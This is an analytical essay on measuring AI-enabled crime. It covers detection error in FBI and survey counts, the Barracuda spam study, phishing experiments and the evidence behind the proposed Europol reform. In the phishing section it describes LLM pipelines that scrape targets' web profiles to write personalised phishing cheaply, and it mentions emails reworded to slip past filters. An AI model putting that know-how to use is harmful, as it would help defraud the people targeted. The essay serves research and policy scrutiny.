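People who look for evidence that criminals use AI tend to find less than official warnings suggest. Threat assessors answer that AI leaves few traces. In an August 2026 press release, INTERPOL writes that AI makes attacks "increasingly difficult for victims and platforms to detect". According to iTnews, the FBI thinks its count of AI complaints could be too low. Critics object that no data could count against the claim that criminal use of AI is spreading if assessors treat many cases as proof of it and few cases as a sign that it is well hidden. Van Duyne and Vander Beken objected to Europol's first assessments on similar grounds.

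How much police can learn from finding no AI use depends on how well their examiners recognise it. Suppose a fifth of fraud gangs use AI, and police examine laptops from 50 gangs without finding any sign of it. If examiners recognise AI use nine times out of ten, the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 20,000, so police could safely conclude that fewer than a fifth of gangs use it. If examiners recognise it one time in twenty, the chance would be 60%, and police would learn very little from the search. An assessor who says that AI use is hidden should therefore estimate how much of it the agency's methods miss.

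### Why AI goes unnoticed

Only 13.7% of online fraud victims surveyed for the Australian Institute of Criminology, a government research body, had officially reported their latest incident (Voce and Morgan, *Cybercrime in Australia 2025*, 2026). Those who do report often can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote to them. If one in ten of them recognised AI, official reports would identify only about one in 70 AI-enabled frauds.

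Official forms and offence codes seldom record what software the offender used, so governments use broader categories. In March 2026 the Home Office received a parliamentary question about trends in online fraud, including investment fraud that uses deepfakes. *Social Media* (Jarvis, 2026), the minister's written answer, cited an estimate that nearly half of all frauds in the year to March 2024 were "online-enabled". That category includes frauds that use a deepfake of a celebrity as well as those in which a seller never delivers a secondhand sofa.

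Many investigators can't recognise the use of AI in crimes either. In INTERPOL's African survey, only 22% of digital forensic units had working knowledge of AI-driven threats, and only 8% of intelligence analysts had advanced expertise. Many countries' cybercrime units have fewer than ten staff.

INTERPOL's account of sextortion, or blackmail with intimate images, shows how easily an assessor can assume that AI is involved. INTERPOL says sextortion surged in 2025, "likely because of" AI's ability to make realistic fakes. Yet most of the 600,000 detections it cites came from campaigns run through Phorpiex, a network of hijacked computers that sends mass emails threatening to release intimate material. The senders can be bluffing, which doesn't require AI or a fake image.

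AI sometimes leaves traces. Sublime Security's *Using AI signals within malicious email for attack detection and threat hunting* describes a phishing campaign that Microsoft detected in August 2025. The attackers hid malicious code in image files, and Microsoft's AI security tool classified the code as written by a language model, partly because of its long, overly descriptive names and needlessly elaborate structure. These clues are useful but not conclusive, because some programmers write that way too, and an attacker can ask a chatbot for messier code.

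Companies that submitted child abuse files to NCMEC had marked only about 7% of those its staff classed as AI-generated over three years, which gives a rough measure of how much goes unnoticed in this area.

### Correcting a count for its mistakes

Statisticians have a standard correction for imperfect detection, which needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real AI cases that get an AI label. Specificity is the share of cases without AI that correctly go without one. The observed share of labelled cases combines the real cases that somebody recognised with the false labels, and rearranging that sum gives:

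true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the FBI data, 2.2% of complaints have an AI label. If victims or analysts recognise a tenth of AI cases and wrongly label 1% of the others, the true share would be (0.022 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.1 + 0.99 − 1), or about 13%. Out of 100,000 complaints, roughly 13,300 would involve AI, and 1,330 of those would have the label. Another 870 or so would have the label but not involve AI.

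The answer changes a great deal with small changes in the assumptions.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share | Labelled complaints that involve AI | Unlabelled complaints that involve AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 22% | 100% | 20% |
| 10% | 99% | 13% | 61% | 12% |
| 50% | 99% | 2.4% | 56% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 98% | 2.5% | 11% | 2.3% |

If nine in ten AI cases go unrecognised and 1% of complaints without AI are wrongly labelled as involving it, the estimated true share of complaints involving AI is 13%. Raising the false-label rate to 2% cuts that estimate to 2.5%, because complaints without AI are so numerous that false labels then outnumber correct ones. At a rate of 2.2%, false labels could account for the whole count.

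SecureWorld called the FBI's loss figure a minimum. The FBI's complaint count is a minimum only if unrecognised AI cases outnumber complaints wrongly labelled as involving AI. They may well, but the FBI labels any complaint that mentions AI, so it may wrongly label more than 1% of the complaints that don't involve AI (a specificity below 99%).

The British figure shows that specificity differs between reporting systems. Victims identified AI as a factor in only about 0.3% of reports. At a specificity of 99%, the formula would give an impossible negative share, so the British service must wrongly label fewer than three reports in a thousand as involving AI. If specificity were 99.9% and the service recognised a tenth of AI cases, the true share would be about 1.8%.

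An audit could replace these guesses. The FBI could draw 200 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled complaints at random and have trained investigators use recordings, seized devices and platform records to work out which ones involved AI. If the true share were 13%, they should find AI in about 120 complaints from each group. If it were 2.4% and victims recognised half of all cases, they should find about 110 among the labelled complaints but only 13 among the unlabelled ones. If it were 2.5% and some labels were false, they should find about 23 in each group.

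The main difficulty is establishing whether AI was used when police have no suspect or laptop to examine. They could estimate sensitivity using evidence seized in a raid. If a scam centre's server shows which victims a chatbot had contacted, police can check how many of them mentioned AI in their complaints. To estimate specificity, the FBI could apply its AI label to complaints from before November 2022, when few offenders had a capable chatbot and most mentions of AI would have been false leads. This would probably understate today's error rate, because the public now hears much more about AI. Each type of crime would need its own estimates, because victims notice AI more easily in some crimes than in others.

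### Asking people what happened to them

Surveys reach victims who never went to the police, but still depend on what those victims noticed. Voce and Morgan questioned 10,593 adult internet users between May and July 2025. They asked about concrete experiences because people may not know terms such as "ransomware". For malicious software, they asked about things like programs that opened and closed by themselves.

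One survey question asked whether somebody had created fake videos or photos of the respondent, with "deep fakes" as an example. About 0.5% of respondents, or around 53 people, said this had happened in the past year. That is one respondent in 200, so people who ticked the box by mistake, or because an acquaintance had edited a photo by hand, could account for the whole figure. The survey also misses fakes that the person in them never saw. Respondents came from online panels that reward members for answering questionnaires, so they were not a random sample of Australians, although the researchers weighted the answers to match the population.

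Other Australian surveys have produced much higher figures by asking different questions. *Perceived risk of victimisation by artificial intelligence enabled crimes* (Voce, Voce and Morgan, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Umbach and colleagues in which 3.7% of 1,651 adults had been victims of deepfake pornography. That question included threats to post such material, and there is no mention of a one-year limit. Bolivar's *Older Australians face rising scam losses as AI fuels fraud* reports that 25% of Australians aged 50 and over had experienced an "AI-related scam", most often an AI-generated phishing email or message. Recipients can rarely tell whether AI wrote a message, so the 25% is better evidence that people suspected AI than that scammers used it.

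Voce and colleagues asked 6,292 people about their fears of AI-enabled crime rather than their experiences of it. Half were worried about becoming victims, and 18.7% thought it likely within a year. The researchers think people probably overestimate the risk. Respondents called AI location tracking common more often than any other misuse, though the researchers point out that it isn't obvious what AI contributes to it. These answers could help a government plan a public information campaign, but they don't measure how much AI-enabled crime occurs.

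The Australian survey's totals may be more informative than its question about deepfakes, because respondents didn't have to recognise AI to be counted. If AI were causing a wave of fraud, more people would be losing money, whether or not they knew AI was involved. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of respondents who had fallen victim to online fraud rose from 9.7% to 11.1%, after adjustment for differences between the two samples. Average losses did not change. Identity crime fell from 22.1% to 20.4%, and although AI is particularly good at impersonation, fewer people said that someone had impersonated them online.

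So AI probably added no more than about 1.4 percentage points to fraud victimisation that year, unless something else was reducing fraud. This is possible. Voce and Morgan suggest, for example, that tougher checks by banks may explain why criminals got into fewer financial accounts. But an assessor who believes AI had a much larger effect would have to explain what offset it.

England and Wales have a stronger survey, because the Crime Survey selects households at random. According to the UK government's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029*, about one adult in 14 was a victim of fraud in the year to September 2025. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* praises the survey's detailed tables on the nature of fraud, but notes that in 2023 a shortage of resources led the national statistics office to stop publishing the bulletin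 that explained them.

This survey would suit questions about symptoms, such as whether a caller had sounded like a relative who turned out not to have called. Even then, the numbers would be small. Among 30,000 adults, about 2,100 would be fraud victims, and if 3% of them had heard a cloned voice, that would be about 60 people. This is enough for a rough estimate, but not to detect a modest change from one year to the next.

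### Testing the messages themselves

Researchers can examine what scammers send instead of relying on victims. The email security company Barracuda did this with researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago for *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). They ran unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025 through software trained to recognise AI-written text.

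The researchers assumed that people had written all the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they counted any of these that the software flagged as AI-written as false alarms. This gave them an error rate for the software, which the FBI doesn't have for its label. They estimated that by April 2025, AI was writing 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise messages.

Barracuda's 14% figure is the better guide to crime because a lot of spam is just advertising. It also supports the assessors' argument about hidden AI use. Only 0.5% of the FBI's business email compromise complaints for 2025 had an AI label. If the emails behind those complaints were like the ones Barracuda studied, the label identified at most about 4% of the AI-written ones. The comparison is rough because Barracuda counted emails and the FBI counted complaints, but it suggests that a sensitivity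 of 10% is too high for written fraud.

Barracuda's study also provides one of the few claims about trends in criminal use of AI that are based on repeating the same measurement over time. One weakness is that office workers have changed how they write since 2022, partly by using AI themselves, so a fraudster who imitates current business emails without using AI may trigger the detector more often than in the baseline period. The emails also went mostly to countries where English is widely spoken, and Barracuda sells protection against such attacks.

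The study provides little evidence about uplift. AI-written emails were more formal than those written by people and contained fewer mistakes, but they conveyed no more urgency. Some were reworded copies of one another, apparently to find versions that got past filters. Barracuda concludes that attackers were mainly using AI to improve their wording and possibly their English, not to change their tactics. A gang could use AI this way in every email it sends without increasing its number of victims.

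Without such a baseline, researchers can rely only on timing. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of phone scam messages posted on Reddit, found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scams that try to get the recipient to reply. The paper notes that chatbots became widely available in that period, but so did cheap kits for building phishing campaigns. It acknowledges that it can't tell human from AI text or measure AI's influence.

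### How well AI can phish

Experiments can measure what AI adds because the researchers know whether a person or an AI wrote each message. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), the largest experiment to test personalised emails, targeted 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. A program searched the web for each person's email address and read the first five results. AI models running on the researchers' own computers then summarised the information about the person and used it to write a personalised email.

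| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked the link | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, written by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

(Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the first row, which is the share of emails sent rather than delivered.)

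Using AI made no difference to the click rate for generic emails, but the researchers conclude that personalisation "almost triples" it. However, the search had found nothing about most recipients of the generic emails, and these people may differ from colleagues with a public profile. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people with a profile. Among them, the AI-written generic email got click rates of 5.6% to 7.6%, depending on how much information was online. On this fairer comparison, personalisation raised clicks by about half, although only about 300 people with profiles were sent the AI-written generic email.

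More information about the target did not make the AI's emails more effective. People with the longest profiles had the lowest click rate, 6.3%, apparently in part because the models paraphrased long profiles into vague emails.

The human expert was more than twice as persuasive as the AI but far slower. Researching and writing 100 emails took 11 hours and 40 minutes, or about 29 minutes per click. The AI emails cost around three cents each, or roughly 30 cents per click. A gang that wants to reach thousands of people would therefore have good reason to accept the AI's lower success rate.

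Real attacks could be more or less successful than this. The university had warned its staff about phishing a week earlier, which probably reduced clicks, and stronger models were available. But the emails bypassed the spam filter, and clicking a link is only the first step towards losing a password or money. Click rates also vary widely between workplaces. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier study of 36,699 people in which AI-written emails got more than 30% to click, particularly in smaller companies.

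In an experiment with 101 people, Heiding and colleagues (2026) found that phishing emails from AI and from human experts each got 54% of recipients to click, compared with 56% when a person helped the AI and 12% in a control group. Each group had only about 25 people, so one click changes the rate by four percentage points, and the result is weak evidence that AI has caught up. The researchers also tested AI as a defence by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether emails looked suspicious, and it detected 97.25% of the phishing emails in their larger test with no false alarms.

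These experiments show that AI can personalise phishing cheaply and that some people fall for it. They can't show that criminals do this, and many offenders on the hacking forums praise a tool and then fail to make money with it. Barracuda's emails show that attackers do use AI, but mainly to polish text.

Barracuda could search its own archive for the missing evidence. Czybik and colleagues quote Barracuda's estimate that personalised emails make up only 0.1% of phishing, though the company links them to 66% of data breaches. At that rate, a random sample of 100,000 phishing emails from a typical year should contain about 100 personalised ones. If criminals have adopted the method that worked at the German university, samples of the same size from 2025 and 2026 should contain many more, and the AI detector should flag most of the additional ones.

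## What evidence should policymakers demand before they act?

Ministers rarely have the audits and repeated surveys that would show how much crime involves AI, and they must sometimes decide without them. How much evidence they need depends on what they are deciding. If the threat turns out to be small, a bank that texted its customers a warning about fake celebrity videos has lost little, but a parliament that let police store data about people not suspected of a crime may be unable to undo the damage.

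The reasoning that justifies an early warning can guide both decisions. A government should act when p × H > C, where p is the probability that the threat is real, H is the harm that acting would prevent if it is real, and C is the cost of acting. The probability must therefore exceed C / H. H is usually only a small part of the total harm.

### A text message and a police database

British fraud victims who identified AI as a factor reported losing £9.6 million in 2025-26. Suppose a text-message campaign about fake investment videos costs £100,000 and would prevent 5% of those losses, or £480,000, if the videos caused them. The campaign is then worth running if there is more than a 21% chance that the videos caused the losses, and victims' own accounts are good enough evidence that the chance is that high.

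Suppose a government wants to make phone and internet companies keep more data so that police can trace AI-enabled fraud. The scheme costs €200 million a year to run, and ministers value the loss of privacy at another €100 million. If such fraud is widespread, the scheme prevents €400 million of losses a year, a net gain of €100 million. If it is rare, the scheme prevents only €100 million, a net loss of €200 million. The government should go ahead only if the chance that the fraud is widespread is above two-thirds.

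That threshold depends heavily on the value ministers place on privacy. If they gave it no value, the threshold would fall to one-third. If they valued it at €200 million a year, the scheme could at best break even. Ministers cannot determine the right value by measuring crime.

Whether a government can reverse its decision also matters. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the fraud is widespread, just above the threshold, and a €5 million study could settle the question within a year. The table shows the net benefit over ten years.

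| Option | If the fraud is widespread | If it is rare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a law now that stays in force for ten years | +€1,000 million | −€2,000 million | +€100 million |
| Do the study first, and legislate only if the fraud is widespread | +€895 million | −€5 million | +€625 million |
| Pass a law now that expires after a year if the study finds the fraud is rare | +€995 million | −€205 million | +€635 million |

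Waiting gives up a year of benefits but avoids a 30% chance of ten bad years. The law with an expiry date does slightly better still, so a government short of evidence can partly compensate by making its decision easy to reverse. This works only if parliament lets the law lapse and police delete what they have collected.

### Precaution or evidence first

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to judge. Governments may get stuck with measures that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

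*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments will systematically neglect certain risks if they hold regulation to too high a standard of evidence. It points out that calls for "evidence-based policy" served to delay regulation and protect industry in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. The paper recommends that regulators start by making it easier to identify, study and debate the risks of AI, and it sets out 15 goals for doing so.

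Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues argue in a 2025 *Science* article, "Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy", that scientific understanding should inform policy and that policy should in turn speed up the production of evidence. Eight of them also helped write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) for a working group that advised Governor Gavin Newsom.

These positions are closer than they sound, because both would have governments use policy to produce evidence. A law requiring AI companies to publish their total use alongside their misuse cases would fit both. The positions differ more over what a government should do before it has that evidence.

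The tobacco precedent is a poor guide to police powers. Tobacco companies profited from delay, so a high evidence threshold served the people causing the harm. With surveillance, the agency describing the threat gains staff and powers if ministers believe its account, and much of the burden falls on people who have done nothing wrong. A low threshold would serve that agency. Policymakers who take precaution seriously should also apply it to the remedy, since a police database can do lasting harm too.

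### What depends on Europol's assessments

Europol's executive director introduces the agency's 2026 assessment of internet crime as a "critical call to action". Europol wants online services to keep the same kinds of data for the same length of time, and wants police to have lawful access to it. It says companies have often deleted data by the time investigators ask for it. That is believable, but Europol makes its case in the introduction without saying how many requests for data returned nothing or how many investigations failed as a result, both of which police forces could count.

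The larger request came from the European Commission, whose *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 24 June, would replace the law that governs Europol. The Commission argues that criminal networks operate across borders while information about them stays scattered among national police forces, and that criminals increasingly use AI and digital infrastructure that no member state can efficiently match alone. Under the new law, national police would share data with Europol automatically, and Europol would open support offices in member states and develop technology for all of them.

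The Commission has also suggested doubling Europol's staff and setting aside roughly €3 billion for the agency in the next budget period, according to *EU moves to turn Europol into an operational police force* (Stanciuc, 2026). That sum appears to be the agency's whole budget. The European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *New Europol Regulation*, puts the additional EU funding at €1.053 billion and the cost to member states at another €590 million over seven years. If both sums cover seven years, the reform would cost about €235 million a year, or roughly 50 cents per person in the EU. An agency that supports more than 3,300 operations a year could plausibly prevent that much harm, so the money is not the main difficulty.

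The data powers are harder to justify. Europol can currently process personal data only about people in set categories, such as suspects, victims and witnesses, with some exceptions. The new law would let it process data about people outside those categories wherever this is necessary and proportionate for its work. The Commission's reason is that police seize phones and servers holding huge amounts of unsorted data, and a person's connection to a crime may become clear only after analysis. Europol would have to keep such data separate, inform its own data protection officer, and delete them once they had served their purpose.

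### What the Commission could show

The European Commission has good figures on how countries share data. By the end of 2025, member states with about a quarter of the EU's population had supplied around 90% of the records that countries had put into one of Europol's main databases, while states with more than half the population had supplied less than 5%. Only 18% of the messages Europol received contained structured data that computers could compare automatically.

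These measurements show a real problem, which is that many police forces send Europol little information or send it in the wrong format. Training and common formats could fix some of that without changing whose data Europol may hold. The Commission also claims that sorting people into categories delays urgent investigations. That would support the new powers directly, but the Commission gives no measure of the delay with that claim.

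The evidence about AI is thinner. To support its claim that the threat has changed, the Commission notes in a footnote that Europol's 2021 assessment of organised crime described AI largely as a future concern, while the 2025 edition places it at the core. But Europol revised its method between those editions, so the new emphasis may not reflect a change in crime. The emphasis is also Europol's own judgement, which the Commission is using to help justify giving Europol more powers.

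The Commission also left capability and technology development out of its impact assessment, the study meant to test whether a law is worth its costs, because these areas already had broad support. Criminals' use of AI would justify these parts of the reform more directly than any others.

The Commission's internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026), which reviews draft impact assessments, gave this one a "positive with reservations" opinion in April. The Board found that the Commission had not sufficiently shown how large the problems were, and asked for observational data. It also asked why Europol needed another reform so soon after the one in 2022, and found the analysis of costs and of effects on fundamental rights insufficient. In the published proposal, the European Commission calls this "a positive opinion", though it lists most of the improvements the Board requested and writes that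 it strengthened the evidence in response.

By then the political decision was well advanced. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in March that Magnus Brunner, the commissioner for internal affairs, said the EU aimed to provide enough money to double Europol's staff. The Commission began its main evidence-gathering that July. The digital rights network EDRi (2025) objected at the time that evaluating the old law while preparing its replacement biased the evaluation towards a new law. The complaint was fair, because officials would find it awkward to report that Europol needed only better data formats after their commissioner had publicly backed doubling its staff.

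Agence Europe's *Magnus Brunner unveils four strategic priorities for Europol's next mandate* describes how Brunner presented the reform to a parliamentary committee the following March, a month before the Board's opinion. One of the priorities was to win the "technological arms race". When the European Commission launched the package in June, commissioners told journalists about an operation that had led to 22 arrests and the seizure of a tonne of cocaine. The operation supports the case for police cooperation, but police carried it out under the existing rules.

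### The objections to the reform

EDRi's *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight* (2026), by the coalition Protect Not Surveil, notes that the proposal is the third Europol reform in six years. The coalition objects that Europol could store data about people with no link to crime and use biometric data, such as faces and fingerprints, more freely. It also objects to weaker supervision, because Europol could begin sensitive data processing without approval from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, if it considered the matter urgent or if the Supervisor did not reply within two months.

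Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) describes the new powers as permission to go "fishing for data". It adds that former Europol officials told journalists in May that the agency had for years run "shadow systems" outside its data protection rules. If they are right, this weakens the case for safeguards that depend on Europol supervising itself.

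The coalition goes too far when it writes that Europol could process personal data "indiscriminately", because the law would still require each use to be necessary and proportionate. But Europol would do much of that assessment itself. Eunews (2026) reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, supports a stronger Europol but wants tighter limits on how long it keeps data and for what purposes, and clear criteria for when processing is necessary.

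The Commission answers that there is no evidence that the powers Europol gained in 2022 have harmed fundamental rights, and it credits the safeguards that came with them. This supports keeping those safeguards more than loosening them, because Europol's record under strict rules cannot show how it would behave under looser ones.

Parliament and the national governments decide on the law together, and they can consider each part of it separately. Common data formats are cheap and reversible, and the Commission's figures are enough to justify them. Extra staff could arrive in stages, each depending on what the previous one achieved. The power to process data about people outside the present categories is the hardest to reverse, because analysts may already have used or shared the data by the time a court objects. Before granting it, lawmakers could ask how many investigations those categories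 delayed in 2025, and by how long. If they do grant it, they could set an expiry date.

### A taskforce to do the counting

A smaller proposal in Britain is to set up an AI Crime Taskforce inside the National Crime Agency. It comes from a 2025 report written with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, and announced in Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*. The researchers judged that criminals' use of AI was at an early stage but that there was widespread evidence of a "substantial acceleration".

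They spent four months consulting and interviewing people in government, industry and law enforcement in Britain and Europe. Interviews are a sensible way to find out what investigators lack and where they have seen AI used, but they are weak evidence that AI-enabled crime is accelerating, because an investigator who sees more AI this year may simply have learned to recognise it. Some interviewees may also have stood to gain from a new police unit.

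Still, the proposal needed less evidence than the Europol reform. One of the taskforce's jobs would be to collect data from police forces across Britain and log how criminal groups use AI. It would be unreasonable to refuse a unit meant to measure a problem because nobody has measured it yet. If ten analysts cost £800,000 a year, and there were a 10% chance that their figures would stop a minister from wasting £20 million on the wrong fraud programme, they would save £2 million on average, more than twice what they cost.

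The researchers also wanted the taskforce to disrupt criminal networks and speed up police use of AI. The budget of a unit with those duties would depend on the threat it measures. Independent statisticians should therefore design the log and publish the counts, including how many times officers looked for AI and found none.

### The rules that exist

Britain's Code of Practice for Statistics, which has a basis in law, already expects producers of official statistics to explain their methods, state the limits of their data and correct mistakes openly. The UK Statistics Authority can withdraw its seal of approval, as it did in 2014 for police-recorded crime figures, because it doubted that forces were recording offences reliably.

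But agencies publish threat assessments as intelligence judgements rather than official statistics, so in practice the code does not bind them. It covers the fraud survey that the National Crime Agency quotes, but not the agency's own description of what the survey shows. An agency can choose to follow the code, and has good reason to if it gives ministers dozens of figures.

Other rules leave similar gaps. Europol must grade each piece of intelligence it holds, but it doesn't have to share those grades with readers of its assessments. The American directive on analysis covers probability and confidence but applies only to intelligence agencies. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board can send an impact assessment back for more evidence, but it doesn't review the threat assessments the Commission relies on, so a weak claim can enter a strictly reviewed document as a footnote.

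### Eight things to ask for

Most of the errors in published claims about AI-enabled crime would have been easy to prevent. The table lists what policymakers could require and when they should insist on it.

| What the agency should publish | A failure it would help prevent | When to insist |
|---|---|---|
| Its definition of AI-enabled crime | The FBI's label covers complaints about AI trading robots that never existed | Every claim |
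| The total behind each count, and how it chose the cases | AI appears in more case files because police looked for it | Any claim that a crime is common or rising |
| Survey questions and the number of answers | INTERPOL's 55% of "cases" was probably a share of countries | Any survey figure |
| The origin of each figure | A projection of 8 million deepfakes turned into a fact | Every claim |
| A probability and, separately, a confidence level | Readers can't tell a well-supported "likely" from a guess | Any forecast |
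| Scores for its past forecasts | Nobody can check whether "almost certainly" came true | Costly or lasting measures |
| Corrections, next to the original claim | Amazon's false matches stayed in the public count for months | Every claim |
| A way for outside researchers to check the evidence | Nobody outside Europol can test its claim that AI "multiplied the volume" of abuse material | Powers that are hard to reverse |

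Agencies will object that much of their evidence is secret. That is a serious objection to publishing case files, but a weak one to publishing most of the list. Publishing a definition or a questionnaire doesn't expose an informant. If the number of files might identify someone, analysts can write "fewer than five", as statisticians do with small groups. An agency can score secret forecasts internally and publish only the average, provided someone outside the team judges the outcomes.

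Giving researchers access is more difficult because police files name victims and suspects, so police could not simply hand over copies, as the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre does with its forum posts. They could instead let a few vetted researchers read a random sample on police premises and take away only counts. The agency could remove details that would expose a source, but it should not be able to block a conclusion it dislikes.

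Speed matters most for warnings, which need little of this evidence. An agency could write on the day of a raid: "Police have found voice-cloning software in two fraud cases this month. We do not know how common it is." Those sentences give the evidence and its limits, and a bank can act on them. The total number of cases and a comparison with earlier years can follow within, say, six months. Until they do, ministers should keep to measures they can easily reverse.

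An agency might also object to the cost. The most expensive item is usually an audit to establish how many cases really involve AI. If the FBI spent five hours checking each of 1,200 complaints, at $75 an hour, the audit would cost $450,000, about 0.05% of the $893 million in losses reported in complaints with its AI label. Even at 50 hours per complaint, it would cost $4.5 million. Small agencies can't afford such an audit, but several items on the list, such as a survey's questions, cost almost nothing to publish.

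Casper and colleagues would probably also object that anyone who wants to delay action can always ask for one more study. Ministers can guard against this by setting a deadline for the evidence and deciding in advance what they will do if it doesn't arrive. They should also apply the same requirements to everyone who makes a claim, whether it is an AI company telling a parliament that misuse of its models is rare or a police agency saying that misuse is common.

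Agencies may resist publishing corrections most, because critics can quote an admitted mistake against them. Ministers can reduce this resistance by counting published corrections in an agency's favour when they set its budget.

The Europol reform gives lawmakers a chance to enforce the list. The European Commission promises that the new law will help Europol produce more "structured, automated and comparable" statistics, which the Commission wants to use to monitor how well the law works. Lawmakers could require those statistics to include a yearly count of cases involving AI, using a fixed definition, alongside the total number of cases. In Britain, the home secretary could ask the National Crime Agency to apply the statistics code to every figure in its next assessment, which would not require a new law.
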